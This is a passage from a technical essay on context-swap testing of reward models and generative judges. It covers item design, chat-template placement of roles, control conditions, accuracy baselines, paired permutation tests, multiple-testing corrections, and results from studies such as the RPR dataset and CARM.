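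Some items will remain contested. Suppose 70 of 100 judges prefer the technical answer for a nursing student, and 55 of another 100 prefer it for a family caregiver. These votes support predicting a smaller margin for the caregiver, but not a reversal. In the Bradley-Terry model, the corresponding margins are ln(0.70/0.30) ≈ 0.85 and ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.20, which gives an interaction contrast of about 0.65. The tester can keep the item as a change in margin and predict only the sign of the contrast, since reward models score on different scales. If the judges split evenly in both contexts, or their reasons show that they imagined different situations, the tester should rewrite the item or drop it. The tester should set the rule for dropping items before scoring, to avoid the temptation to call an item contested after a favored model fails it.

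### Directions that psychologists have measured

For personal relationships, the predicted direction can come from measurements in moral psychology. Earp, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social relationships shape moral wrongness judgments*, first asked 423 people in the United States what they expect of 20 relationships. The researchers distinguished four functions: care (helping without expecting a return), reciprocity (dealings between equals), hierarchy (unequal authority) and mating (sexual partnership). Negative ratings meant that a relationship should not serve a function. The average rating for care was 92 for romantic partners, 25 for roommates and 8 for a boss and employee.

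They then ran what amounts to a context-swap test on people. Each of 1,320 new participants considered one of ten relationships and rated how wrong the same twelve everyday actions would be in it, such as refusing a reasonable order or walking away from someone who is crying. The first group's expectations, together with measures of how common and how specific each action was, accounted for 63% of the variance in the new participants' average ratings. Refusing an order seemed worse where people expected more hierarchy, and neglecting someone's emotional needs seemed worse where they expected more care, according to Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues (2025) in *The need for an empirical research program regarding human–AI relational norms*.

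A tester can turn this into a prediction about two replies. If one reply attends to a person's distress and the other ignores it, the first should score higher relative to the second when the relationship calls for more care. The study measured the wrongness of actions, though, and a less caring reply may be slightly worse without being wrong. Earp and colleagues also note that the ratings for most of these mild actions did not differ dramatically between relationships. Their data therefore support predicting a change in the margin between the two scores more often than a reversal of their order.

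The method didn't work for reciprocity. For the other three functions, relationships with similar expectations had similar wrongness ratings, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.69, but for reciprocity the correlation was −0.10 and not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that they combined two different things, since business partners keep track of favors while friends respond to each other's needs. These results are therefore not a good basis for predicting the better reply to someone who wants a favor repaid.

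The predicted direction can also differ between cultures. Earp and colleagues cite a study in which American wives thought a husband should care more for his wife than for his mother, while Egyptian wives thought the reverse. *Do Social Relationships Influence Moral Judgment?* reports, from a review of earlier work, that people accept cruel remarks about their weight from parents but consider them taboo from colleagues. That may not hold everywhere. If the prediction depends on the country, the context should name it, and the judges should come from there.

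People may also expect different things of a role when an AI holds it. In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Interaction*, Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues (2025) surveyed 432 US adults about seven relationships, either between two people or between a person and a superintelligent AI. Respondents often resisted applying norms of care to the AI versions, and thought that a human student should have as much authority as an AI teacher. The imagined AI was far more advanced than the chatbots of the time, so the results may not apply to an ordinary tutoring app. Still, norms for human tutors are a weak basis for predictions about a prompt that begins "You are a tutor." A tester can avoid this problem by asking for a message that one person will send to another, because human norms apply directly to such a message.

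### Facts that come with a role

Even a one-word swap changes more than one fact. A reader who learns that the asker is a pharmacist will also assume the asker is an adult with professional training who can look up a drug and is probably asking about someone else. "Patient" suggests less training and a personal stake in the answer, and the model may respond to any of these implied facts.

Some differences between the pharmacist and the patient are part of the role. Training is a large part of what makes someone a pharmacist, so a swap that held it constant would no longer test the role. A third context, in which a pharmacist has been prescribed both drugs, can separate out the personal stake. If the plain answer gains as much there as it does for an ordinary patient, the model is responding to the stake rather than to the lack of training.

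Closely related roles also limit the number of implied facts. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues compared a mergers-and-acquisitions lawyer with a professor of corporate law, who shares the lawyer's subject but has a different professional stance. They also compared the law professor with a general professor, who has the same academic stance but a different specialty. They were studying how language models represent roles internally, but the same pairs would work in a context-swap test of a reward model. A change in margin between the lawyer and the law professor is unlikely to come from legal knowledge.

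Relationships also imply facts. In the study by Earp and colleagues, the judges who classified the actions thought that walking away from a crying person undermines care most, but also undermines mating to some extent. Replacing a roommate with a romantic partner therefore changes two relevant expectations. This can make the effect harder to explain and also larger, because actions that undermined several functions drew harsher judgments. The original article stated that last finding backwards, and *Author Correction* (Earp, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2024) fixed it.

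### Rewriting twice

Testers who need thousands of items may have a language model rewrite the contexts, but this introduces unintended changes. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for responses. It describes a way to estimate causal effects from imperfect rewrites, and the method measures how much a reward model's score depends on one attribute of a response, such as its sentiment.

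Language models tidy up the text they rewrite, so asking one to change a single attribute of a response and then comparing the scores doesn't isolate the effect of that attribute. In one example, a film review that began with a vowel and was full of typos scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also corrected the typos, and the new version scored −5.6. Comparing the two scores would wrongly suggest that beginning with a vowel lowers the score by two points.

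RATE rewrites the review again, back to a version that begins with a vowel, and compares the two rewrites:

effect = R(rewrite of the rewrite) − R(rewrite) = −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0

The rewriter has removed any typos from both versions, so correcting them does not affect the comparison. The researchers repeated this with typos in a growing share of the words in reviews that began with a vowel. Estimates from a single rewrite became less accurate as the share grew, while those from two rewrites stayed near zero.

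Their proof that the errors cancel on average requires two assumptions. The first is that the unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, so the rewriter can't fix more typos when it removes the vowel than when it restores it. The second is that the effect of those changes on the score is added to the effect of the attribute. The method also assumes that the rewriter succeeds in changing the attribute, which the researchers could check only by reading the rewrites.

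A tester could apply the same procedure to contexts, using margins in place of scores. A language model rewrites a pharmacist's context as a patient's, then rewrites the result as a pharmacist's again. The margin in the restored pharmacist's context minus the margin in the patient's context estimates the interaction contrast. Suppose the original context is a hasty note and the technical answer leads by 0.4 points. It trails by 0.3 in the patient's context and leads by 0.6 in the restored pharmacist's context. A single rewrite gives a contrast of 0.7, and two rewrites give 0.9. The single rewrite gives a smaller contrast because it also tidied the prose, which raised the technical answer's margin by 0.2 and hid part of the role's effect.

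Rewriting twice would not remove the effects of facts that a role implies. If the language model adds worry whenever it writes about a patient and removes it whenever it writes about a pharmacist, the unintended change depends on the direction of the rewrite. The first assumption then fails, and the estimate still includes the effect of the worry. Writing both versions by hand is simpler for short contexts. The double rewrite would be more useful for long ones, such as real conversations that mention the user's job several times.

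### A complete item of each type

The reversal item repairs the drug question. The request no longer hints at who is asking, and each answer has 30 words.

- Contexts: "The user is a pharmacist, not a patient." / "The user is a patient, not a pharmacist."
- Request: "Is clarithromycin safe with simvastatin?"
- Answer A: "Contraindicated. Clarithromycin is a strong CYP3A4 inhibitor and raises simvastatin exposure, with a risk of myopathy and rhabdomyolysis. Suspend simvastatin for the course, or consider azithromycin if the indication allows."
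- Answer B: "Don't take them together. The antibiotic makes the statin build up in your body, which can damage your muscles. Ask your doctor today about pausing the statin or switching antibiotics."
- Prediction: A wins for the pharmacist and B for the patient.
- Grounds: the medication guide rule supports B for the patient. Blind judgments from pharmacists would have to support A for the pharmacist.

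In the next item, the swap should change the size of the margin but not its sign. Both senders live with the user, and neither is a romantic partner, so the swap mainly changes how much care people expect. It also changes what reciprocity they expect, and no wording can prevent that.

- Contexts: "The user lives with the sender, who is a sibling." / "The user lives with the sender, who is a roommate."
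- Request: "Write a reply to this text: 'Failed my driving test again. Sitting in the car crying.'"
- Answer A: "I'm so sorry. Do you want to call me and talk about it?"
- Answer B: "That's bad luck. You can always book another test online for next month."
- Prediction: A wins in both contexts, by more for the sibling.
- Grounds: US participants expected strong care between siblings and much less between roommates, and such expectations predicted how wrong it seemed to neglect someone's needs. Blind judges should confirm that A also wins for the roommate.

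The invariance item reuses the request and both answers from the reversal item, so the tester can compare the effect of an irrelevant edit with the effect of changing the role.

- Contexts: "The user is a pharmacist in Leeds." / "The user is a pharmacist in Bristol."
- Prediction: A wins in both contexts, and the margin changes by no more than it does between paraphrases of the Leeds context.
- Grounds: the interaction between the drugs is the same in both cities, and both are in England, so the same national prescribing guidance applies. Replacing Leeds with a city abroad could change which antibiotics are available, and the detail would no longer be irrelevant.

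## Scoring the items and computing the result

Each item needs at least four scores, one for each answer in each role context. For the scores to be meaningful, the tester has to use the reward model's input format and score some control conditions alongside the two roles. The tester then has to compare the results with those that a model that ignores roles would produce.

### Placing the role in the prompt

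A language model takes a single string of text as input. Its chat template turns a list of messages into that string, adding markers that show where each message begins and who wrote it. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, which hosts many open models, warns that the wrong markers can make a model perform drastically worse. The tester should therefore use the reward model's own template and, where possible, its developer's scoring code.

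Some templates have no slot for a system message. Google's open Gemma models up to the third generation have only user and model turns. *Gemma formatting and system instructions* recommends putting system-level instructions for these models in the first user turn. Gemma 4 adds a system turn, as described in Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting*. If a template without the slot drops the system message without an error, the pharmacist's and patient's prompts become the same string, and any reward model will look completely context-blind. Printing both final strings before the run catches this.

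Templates can also add text. Hugging Face's *Chat Templates*, part of the manual for its training library TRL, shows a small Qwen2 model's template, which inserts "You are a helpful assistant." whenever the conversation doesn't start with a system message. A template like this adds context to a prompt that is supposed to have none. It would also add the sentence when the role is moved from the system message to the user turn. Supplying an empty system message prevents both problems.

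If the reward model accepts a system message, the tester should score every item twice, once with the role in the system message and once with the same words at the start of the user turn. A reward model whose training data had few system messages may use a role only when it appears in the user turn. The tester should report results for the two placements separately and choose the main one in advance. "The user is a pharmacist, not a patient." sounds odd in the user's own message, but changing it to "I'm a pharmacist" would change the wording as well as the placement, so the first-person version is better tested as an optional extra condition.

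If the role appears earlier in a conversation, the input has to include the earlier turns, because a script that kept only the final message would delete the role. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski scored the last response in 163 longer conversations with only the final user message as the prompt. Dropping the earlier turns moved scores by an average of 0.57 to 1.08 standard deviations, depending on the model.

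### Scalar reward models

A scalar reward model outputs a number directly. The tester puts each answer in the assistant's turn, runs the model on it once in each context, and records the four numbers.

Small formatting errors, such as omitting the end-of-sequence marker, can ruin these scores. A typical scalar model computes its score from the network's internal state at this marker, which comes at the end of the text. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured how far a response's score fell when a random prompt from another conversation replaced its own, then repeated the measurement without the marker. Five of their six core models have one. Removing it reduced the fall by 1.4 to 3.0 standard deviations for four of them and by 0.57 for the fifth. For Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the fall shrank from 3.16 standard deviations to 0.51, so the score barely reflected whether the response belonged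 to the prompt. Removing the start marker changed the fall by at most 0.12. A tester who omitted the end marker would see weak role effects and might wrongly attribute them to the reward model.

Reproducing a published benchmark result is a good check on the whole setup. The same researchers did this in twelve comparisons covering seven models, and their results were within one percentage point of the published ones. The tester should also say which output produced the scores, because some models have several. ArmoRM has one for helpfulness and another that combines several qualities, and the wrong prompt lowered the first by 3.6 standard deviations and the second by 2.3.

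Inputs also have a maximum length. If the software cuts text from the end, a long role description can push the last words of an answer, and the end marker, past the limit.

### Generative judges

A generative judge is a language model that evaluates answers according to written instructions. It can rate each answer separately or compare two.

For separate ratings, the tester can ask for a digit from 1 to 5 and average the digits, weighting each by the probability the judge assigns to it. If the judge assigns 60% to 5, 30% to 4 and 10% to 3, the score is 4.5. Using only the most likely digit would lose a lot of information and leave many pairs tied. For the three open judges in Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's tests, that digit was 5 for 55% to 77% of responses. Commercial services may not reveal the probabilities, so for two Claude models the researchers averaged ten sampled digits from each,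 but 27% and 36% of the pairs of responses to the same prompt still tied.

For comparisons, the margin is the log-probability of the verdict for one answer minus that of the verdict for the other. Judges often favor a position, so each pair needs scoring in both orders. Suppose the margin for the technical answer is 0.9 when it comes first and −0.3 when it comes second. The estimate is the average, 0.3, and the 0.6 difference between 0.9 and that average is the advantage of coming first. This advantage can outweigh a small difference in quality. In one experiment by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski with responses from similar language models, one judge gave the same verdict in both orders on only 22% to 27% of prompts, and another on 8% to 12%.

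The judge's instructions in a context-swap test should be to choose the answer that is better for the person in the conversation. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which tests how reward models handle superficial edits, instructs its judge to consider logic, accuracy and depth and to ignore style, tone and length. Those instructions fit that purpose but would not suit the drug item, where the two answers differ mainly in style and level of detail. The role should also appear in the conversation being evaluated, because putting "You are a pharmacist" in the judge's own system prompt would assign the role to the judge.

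### Models trained with DPO

A language model trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, can also supply scores, because training raises the probability of preferred answers relative to a reference model, usually the same model before this training. The score of answer y to prompt x is

r(x, y) = β × [log π(y given x) − log π_ref(y given x)] + offset(x)

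where π is the trained model's probability, π_ref is the reference model's, and β is a constant from training. Because the offset cancels only in the margin, a DPO-trained model gives usable margins but no meaningful raw shifts.

Suppose β is 0.1. The log-probabilities of the technical and plain answers are −62 and −50 under the trained model, and −74 and −55 under the reference model. Training raised the technical answer's log-probability by 12 and the plain one's by 5, so the margin is 0.1 × (12 − 5) = 0.7 in favor of the technical answer. Without the reference model, the margin would be 0.1 × (−62 + 50) = −1.2, and the plain answer would rank higher.

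Zang and colleagues leave out the reference model when it isn't available. But almost any language model assigns technical wording a higher probability after the word "pharmacist," and without the reference model, the interaction contrast in a context-swap test would count that increase as a learned preference. When the reference model is used, both models need to receive the same role context.

### Control conditions

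Five controls help to explain a result:

| Condition | What the model scores | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| No context | The request and answers without a role | A correct ranking that is only the model's default |
| Generic prompt | The answers after a fixed instruction, such as "Please respond." | A ranking that depends only on the answers |
| Unrelated prompt | The answers after another item's prompt | A formatting fault, or a model that barely uses prompts |
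| Paraphrases | The same role in different words | An effect of one particular wording |
| Repeat run | The same input again | Random variation in scoring |

If the technical answer leads by 0.6 points when the context names a pharmacist and by 0.5 when it gives no role, the pharmacist context has added only 0.1. The model ranks that half of the item correctly mostly because it scores the technical answer higher even with no role.

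The generic prompt removes the request as well as the role. If the margin stays the same, the model has compared the answers without using the request. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski applied this control to score levels. With the real prompts, a model's average score for a prompt's responses correlated with the average human rating at 0.40 to 0.58. With a generic instruction, the correlation was only −0.03 to 0.15. The models' agreement with people about which prompts had good answers therefore depended on the real prompt.

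In their tests, replacing the prompt changed scores much more than rewording it did. Across seven models, a random prompt lowered scores by an average of 1.09 to 3.65 standard deviations. Random prompts of similar length had almost the same effect, so length doesn't explain the drop. A related prompt that asked for something else lowered scores by an average of 1.08 to 2.55 standard deviations. Paraphrasing the original prompt moved scores up or down by an average of only 0.12 to 0.23.

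These are all raw shifts, so offsets between prompts could have caused them. To check this, the researchers replaced every response with the same polite reply, which thanked the user and promised to help. Each original prompt competed with four random ones. It got the highest score 88% to 99% of the time with the real responses, but 19% to 21% of the time with the fixed reply, close to the 20% expected by chance. The models were therefore detecting whether a response fitted its prompt. The result was less clear for related prompts. For two of the seven models, the original prompt beat three related ones in 43% and 47% of cases even with the fixed reply, where chance is 25%, so offsets explain part of these two models' fall.

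A model can pass the unrelated-prompt control and still ignore roles, because changing the whole question is a much bigger edit than changing "pharmacist" to "patient." If a model fails the control, something more basic is wrong, and the tester should fix the setup before drawing conclusions about roles.

Paraphrases provide the most useful comparison for a role effect. The tester writes two or three versions of each role context and measures how much the margin changes between versions of the same role. If replacing the pharmacist with the patient changes margins no more than rewording the pharmacist's context does, there is no evidence that the role matters. Someone should read the paraphrases before they are used. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had a language model write theirs, a second model judged that about 10% no longer asked for the same task.

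Repeat runs matter little for scalar models. Rescoring three models on different hardware and at higher numerical precision produced scores that correlated with the old ones at 0.9996 or above. Judges that sample their ratings vary much more and need several runs. Repeat runs don't measure variation in training for either type. Small reward models retrained with the same settings ranked 15% to 19% of pairs differently, so a result for one trained model may not hold for another trained in the same way.

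### What a model that ignores roles would score

On a reversal item, average accuracy gives half credit for each role under which the model ranks the two answers correctly. Joint accuracy gives credit only if both rankings are correct.

A context-blind model gives the same ranking under both roles, so it is right under one and wrong under the other on every item. Its average accuracy is therefore exactly 50% and its joint accuracy is 0%, whatever its preferences. A model that guesses independently under each role also averages 50%, but it gets both rankings right on a quarter of the items, so only joint accuracy distinguishes the two models. These baselines require scoring every item under both roles.

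The two accuracies are closely related. Let j be joint accuracy, s the share of items that the model gets right under only one role, and w the share that it gets wrong under both. These cover every possibility, so j + s + w = 1. Average accuracy is a = j + s/2. Doubling a and subtracting 1 gives

2a − 1 = 2j + s − (j + s + w) = j − w

Since w can't be negative, j is at least 2a − 1. Since s can't be negative, j is at most a. An average accuracy of 75% is therefore compatible with any joint accuracy from 50% to 75%.

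On a reversal item, a model that is right under both roles has reversed its ranking in the predicted direction, and a model that is wrong under both has reversed it in the opposite direction. By the equation, average accuracy on these items equals 50% plus half the difference between the shares of correct and incorrect reversals.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski count a tie as wrong when they calculate accuracy, so a context-blind judge that gives the two answers equal scores on 30% of items would average 35%. Giving half credit for a tie restores the 50% baseline for average accuracy, but an item with a tie under either role should still count as wrong for joint accuracy.

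### A run of 200 items

Suppose a reward model scores 200 reversal items. It ranks the answers correctly under both roles on 110 items, under only one role on 80, and under neither on 10. Its average accuracy is (2 × 110 + 80) / 400 = 75%, and its joint accuracy is 110 / 200 = 55%.

| | Right under both | Right under one | Right under neither | Average accuracy | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
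| Context-blind model | 0% | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Independent guessing | 25% | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Model in this run | 55% | 40% | 5% | 75% | 55% |

The usual formula for a proportion gives a 95% interval of

0.55 ± 1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 / 200) = 0.55 ± 0.07

or about 48% to 62%. This is far above the 25% from guessing. The model clearly uses the roles, because it reversed its ranking on 120 items and 110 of those reversals went in the predicted direction. Random reversals would have split about evenly. But it still ranked the answers incorrectly under at least one role on 90 items, which an average accuracy of 75% obscures.

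The 80 items with one correct ranking can be split by which role the model ranked correctly. Suppose each item contrasts a specialist with a lay reader, and the model was right only for the lay reader on 65 of the 80 and only for the specialist on 15. Its accuracy would then be (110 + 65) / 200 = 87.5% for lay readers and (110 + 15) / 200 = 62.5% for specialists. Most of its failures would come from favoring the plain answer when a specialist is asking. An even split would suggest that its preferences vary by topic.

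### The size of the effect and its uncertainty

Accuracy records only which answer scored higher. The average interaction contrast also shows how much the margin changed from one role to the other. Before averaging, the tester sets the sign of each contrast so that a positive number means a change in the predicted direction.

Reward models use different scales, so comparing them requires a standardized contrast, which has two useful versions. Dividing the average contrast by the standard deviation of the contrasts across items shows how consistent the role's effect is. Dividing it by the standard deviation of the margins without a role shows how large the effect is compared with the model's ordinary differences between answers. For example, if the average contrast is 0.9 and the standard deviations are 1.5 for the contrasts and 3.0 for the margins without a role, the results are 0.6 and 0.3.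 The standard deviation of raw scores is a poor choice because it includes the offsets between prompts.

A bootstrap gives an interval for any of these quantities. For the 200-item run, a program draws 200 items at random with replacement, recalculates the result, and repeats this perhaps 2,000 times. The interval covers the middle 95% of the results. All of an item's scores, including those for paraphrases and other placements, must be drawn together because they are not independent.

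Treating the two rankings of each item as separate observations can badly misstate the uncertainty. A context-blind model scores exactly 50% on any set of reversal items, but counting 400 separate rankings would give an interval of about 45% to 55%, which is too wide. On invariance items, counting both rankings makes the interval too narrow, because a model that is right in Leeds is usually right in Bristol too.

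If many items share a request, the tester should resample all the items for a request together, because 200 items built from ten requests give much less evidence about new requests than 200 unrelated items.

### A paired test for each role pair

A tester may also want to know whether the role has an effect for a particular pair, such as lawyer and client. Zang and colleagues developed a test for a related question. They compare a reward model's confidence in the better response before and after an edit, where confidence is the Bradley-Terry probability calculated from the margin. The test has five steps:

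1. Subtract the confidence after the edit from the confidence before it, for each item.
2. Divide the average difference by the standard deviation of the differences. This is the effect size, and multiplying it by the square root of the number of items gives the test statistic, t.
3. Randomly reverse the signs of the differences and recalculate t. Repeat this B times.
4. Count how many of these values are at least as large as the original t. If the count is c, the p-value is (c + 1) / (B + 1).
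5. Conclude that the model has a problem only if the p-value is below a chosen threshold and the effect size is above a chosen tolerance.

Reversing signs works because an edit with no systematic effect should raise confidence about as often as it lowers it. The same reasoning applies to a context swap if the tester uses interaction contrasts instead of the differences in step 1, since exchanging the two role labels reverses the sign of the contrast. Suppose five items have contrasts of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.1, all in the predicted direction. There are 2⁵ = 32 ways to assign their signs, and only the original one gives an average this high, so the p-value is 1/32, or about 0.03. With 200 items there are too many combinations to check, so the program samples them at random. If B is 999 and three random values match or exceed the original, the p-value is 4/1000 = 0.004.

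Adding 1 to both counts keeps the test from producing too many false positives. With 100 random reversals and a 5% threshold, using c/B would give a false positive about 5.9% of the time. The test also doesn't assume that the differences are normally distributed, and they often weren't for the 26 reward models in Zang and colleagues' study. On skewed data, the test's p-values closely matched those from an established rank-based test, while those from an ordinary t-test often did not.

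Using contrasts also avoids a problem with confidence, which can make a large role effect look small when both margins are already large. For example, a change in margin from 3 to 5 raises confidence only from about 95% to 99%.

The study's ten edits included typing errors and irrelevant usernames in prompts, and synonyms and translations in responses, but none tested roles. On chat questions, over 80% of the models lost a statistically significant amount of confidence under at least one edit, most often a synonym or translation edit.

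The study also gives a reason to measure confidence as well as accuracy. The researchers used ten of the reward models to train two language models each, one with ordinary data and one with edited data. The more confidence a reward model lost under the edits, the worse the language model trained with edited data did against the other, with a rank correlation of −0.88. The correlation for the change in the reward model's accuracy was only −0.26 and not statistically significant. But five of the ten reward models were low-risk and five were high-risk, and choosing extremes tends to strengthen a correlation.

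For invariance items, the tester should measure the absolute size of each change in the margin and check whether it falls within the limit set from paraphrases. A high p-value does not show that the margin stayed the same, because the test may have had too few items to detect a change. Increases and decreases can also cancel in the average.

### Testing many role pairs

If none of the roles has an effect, testing 20 independent role pairs at a 5% threshold still gives at least one false positive 64% of the time. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the reported effects.

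To apply the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, the tester sorts the p-values from lowest to highest and compares the one in position k with 0.05 × k / L, where L is the number of tests. The tester then reports an effect for the largest p-value at or below its cutoff and for every smaller one. Suppose six role pairs have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.030, 0.045, 0.20 and 0.60. The first four cutoffs are about 0.008, 0.017, 0.025 and 0.033. The second p-value is below its cutoff and all the later ones are above theirs, so the tester reports two effects instead of the four with p-values below 0.05.

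Zang and colleagues use a version that accounts for groups of tests. Each test's weight is the estimated probability that it has no real effect, and the procedure divides the test's cutoff by that weight. Tests in groups that seem to contain many real effects therefore get higher cutoffs. The procedure then finds the largest k for which at least k tests meet their cutoffs.

In the same example, suppose the pairs with p-values of 0.001, 0.030 and 0.045 are professional roles with a weight of 0.5, and the other three are personal relationships with a weight of 1. At k = 4, the cutoffs are 0.067 for the professional pairs and 0.033 for the relationship pairs. All three professional pairs and one relationship pair meet their cutoffs, so the tester reports four effects. No larger k works, because the other two p-values are too high.

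The extra discoveries come with a weaker guarantee. The paper's theorem limits the false discovery rate to the target plus several error terms, which are large when there are few tests. With ten tests and a target of 5%, the limit is at least 39% even under favorable assumptions. The actual rate may be much lower, but the ordinary procedure is safer for a small number of role pairs.

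## What tests with scenarios, system prompts and audiences have found

When Pitis and colleagues began the work they published in 2024, they knew of no open dataset in which the context largely determined the better response. The closest was Preference Bench, where each comparison comes with a stated criterion. UltraRM, an open reward model with 13 billion parameters, agreed with the dataset's labels 88.8% of the time without the criterion and 91.0% of the time with it, so a model could do well without seeing the criterion. They therefore built pairs of responses in which changing the context reverses which one is better, and tested whether existing models' preferences changed accordingly.

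### Criteria and scenarios

The Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR) collection started from 42,000 prompts in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, after prompts with an explicitly correct answer had been removed. For each prompt, GPT-4 Turbo wrote two criteria and two good responses, each meant to be the better one under a different criterion. It was told not to use criteria that were direct opposites, such as conciseness and detail. In an item about pineapple pizza, for example, one criterion concerns nutrition and history and the other concerns the economics of the food industry.

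GPT-4 Turbo then reviewed its own proposals. In the review prompt, the researchers warned it that most would be invalid and told it to reject any that failed one of five requirements, which left about 32,000 pairs. Next, it wrote a scenario to imply each criterion and reviewed the scenarios too. If either half of a pair failed, the researchers dropped the whole pair. This left 10,167 pairs for training and 1,000 for testing, with no prompts in common.

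In blind checks, the researchers themselves agreed with 97% of the criteria labels and 95% of the scenario labels. They knew what kind of item to expect, so outsiders might agree less often. The researchers also acknowledge that aiming for clear items made the dataset rather easy.

The table shows how often five models picked the expected response. CARM is a version of Mistral RM trained further on RPR pairs. The last column comes from a separate dataset of system prompts.

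| Model | RPR, no context | RPR, scenario | RPR, criterion | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM (13B) | 52.3% | 77.3% | 87.6% | 65.5% |
| Mistral RM (7B) | 51.0% | 74.9% | 86.7% | 67.9% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 51.6% | 81.1% | 92.5% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.2% | 74.8% | 90.1% | 64.0% |
| CARM (7B) | 51.1% | 96.2% | 98.5% | 78.7% |

Without a context, every model's accuracy was close to 50%, so the responses alone didn't reveal the label. A model that ignored context would have stayed near 50% when given one. UltraRM's accuracy rose by 25 percentage points with the scenario and by 35 with the criterion. GPT-4 Turbo picked the expected response in only 74.8% of the scenarios, even though it had written the items. It rated each response separately with a whole number, and the researchers broke ties at random, so ties probably account for some of its errors.

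These figures don't give the joint accuracy, because Pitis and colleagues don't state whether they scored both contexts of each pair. If they had, a reward model without context would have scored exactly 50%, barring ties. But without context, UltraRM scored 52.3% and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct scored 49.4%. Chance would produce differences from 50% of about this size if the researchers had scored one randomly chosen context from each of the 1,000 pairs.

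### System prompts as the context

To test system prompts, Pitis and colleagues used Multifaceted Bench, a 2024 benchmark from another group that has several system prompts for each user request and a response written to suit each prompt. Pitis and colleagues paired responses to the same request and counted the one written for the current system prompt as better, which gave 918 comparisons. UltraRM chose the better response 50.2% of the time without the system prompt and only 65.5% with it, and no existing reward model exceeded 68.7%.

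Pitis and colleagues suggest that the labels may account for some of the lower agreement, because the dataset wasn't designed for reversals and a response written for one system prompt may suit another just as well. But CARM reached 78.7% without training on this dataset's system prompts, and 86.3% when the researchers added training data from the same collection. The second figure may be higher partly because CARM learned quirks of the collection. Even so, the labels are predictable enough that their flaws can't explain most of UltraRM's errors.

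The result concerns the content of system prompts, not the system message as a separate part of the input. For Mistral RM and CARM, the researchers put the system prompt's text in the user's turn, after a request to maximize the score given "the following criteria or context." The language-model judges received the text as a rating criterion. A reward model might handle this format but ignore the same words in a real system message, or the reverse.

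In *SyRuP*, Kim, Kang and Kim (2026) trained small reward models on about 65,000 comparisons from the same family of data and used them to steer a language model's choice of each next token. With a small Qwen model, a judge's average rating for following the system prompt was 3.25 out of 5 without steering and 3.43 with the learned reward alone. A second signal, which needed no reward training, measured how much the system prompt changed the language model's own next-token scores. This signal alone raised the rating to 3.68, and the two together raised it to 3.95. The learned reward evidently carried some information about the system prompt, but less than the language model's own response to it. Because the experiment rated newly generated text, it can't show whether an existing reward model would rank fixed answers correctly.

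### Instructions to prefer bad answers

In RPR, both responses are good, so following the context never requires choosing a poor answer. Pitis and colleagues also tested contexts that conflict with ordinary standards of quality. They added one of two contexts to 1,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where people had chosen between two responses. One was a request for nonsense and random ratings, and the other was a request for bad examples with an instruction to rate poor responses higher.

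UltraRM agreed with the human choices 77.1% of the time without a context, and 71.9% of the time when told to prefer bad answers. Reversing its usual ranking would have lowered its agreement to 22.9%. With a nonsense context, agreement was 71.8%, when it should have fallen to about 50%.

| Model | Chatbot Arena, no context | Chatbot Arena, prefer bad answers | Preference Bench, no context | Preference Bench, prefer bad answers |
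|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM (13B) | 77.1% | 71.9% | 88.8% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (8B) | 72.7% | 69.8% | 88.3% | 86.5% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 77.8% | 35.2% | 91.6% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 72.0% | 39.3% | 85.4% | 30.9% |
| CARM (7B) | 77.2% | 51.8% | 91.3% | 29.3% |

The instruction hardly changed UltraRM's agreement on Chatbot Arena but lowered it by 42 points on Preference Bench. A single percentage for how much a reward model uses context would be misleading, because the effect depends on the requests and responses as well as the model. The larger language models followed the instruction much better than the smaller ones, though none reversed its preferences completely.

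Ordinary preference data contains almost nothing like an instruction to reward bad answers, so a model that fails to follow one might still use a plausible role. The failure does suggest that general quality can outweigh the context. Some real roles create a milder version of this conflict. For a tutor, a hint may be the better answer even though it looks like an incomplete solution without the role.

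### What further training changed

The context-aware reward model (CARM) shows that some of the neglect is easy to remove. Pitis and colleagues made it by training Mistral RM on about 34,000 comparisons, which took roughly eight hours on one graphics processor. Each RPR training pair supplied two comparisons, one with a criterion and one with a scenario. The other 13,333 came from UltraFeedback and had generic contexts such as "Overall quality."

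Accuracy rose from 74.9% to 96.2% on scenarios and from 86.7% to 98.5% on criteria. GPT-4 Turbo had written both the training and the test items by the same procedure, so these two gains may come partly from the reward model learning its style. The improvement on system prompts, from 67.9% to 78.7%, is better evidence that the training generalized. The same training raised the accuracy of a smaller, 2-billion-parameter reward model from 65.5% to 90.9% on scenarios but only from 59.7% to 68.1% on system prompts.

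The training had little effect on comparisons without a context. Agreement with the human choices in Chatbot Arena fell from 77.6% to 77.2%, while accuracy on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons, rose from 81.8% to 83.8%.

CARM still picked the wrong response for about one system prompt in five. When it was told to prefer bad answers on Chatbot Arena, its rankings became nearly unrelated to quality (51.8% agreement) instead of reversing.

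CARM's accuracy also depended on getting the right context. When GPT-4 inferred a criterion for each Chatbot Arena comparison from the prompt and responses, CARM's agreement with people rose by less than one percentage point, to 78.1%. When GPT-4's input also included the person's choice, agreement reached 90.9%, but a criterion based on that choice can reveal which response the person preferred.

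### Requests written for different readers and styles

The RMGAP benchmark, which Zhou and Li published in May 2026, tests newer reward models on differences in style. Each of its 1,097 items starts with one request and four responses, each following a different style profile. A profile sets one of five levels for each of formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure, and any two profiles in an item differ by at least eight levels in total.

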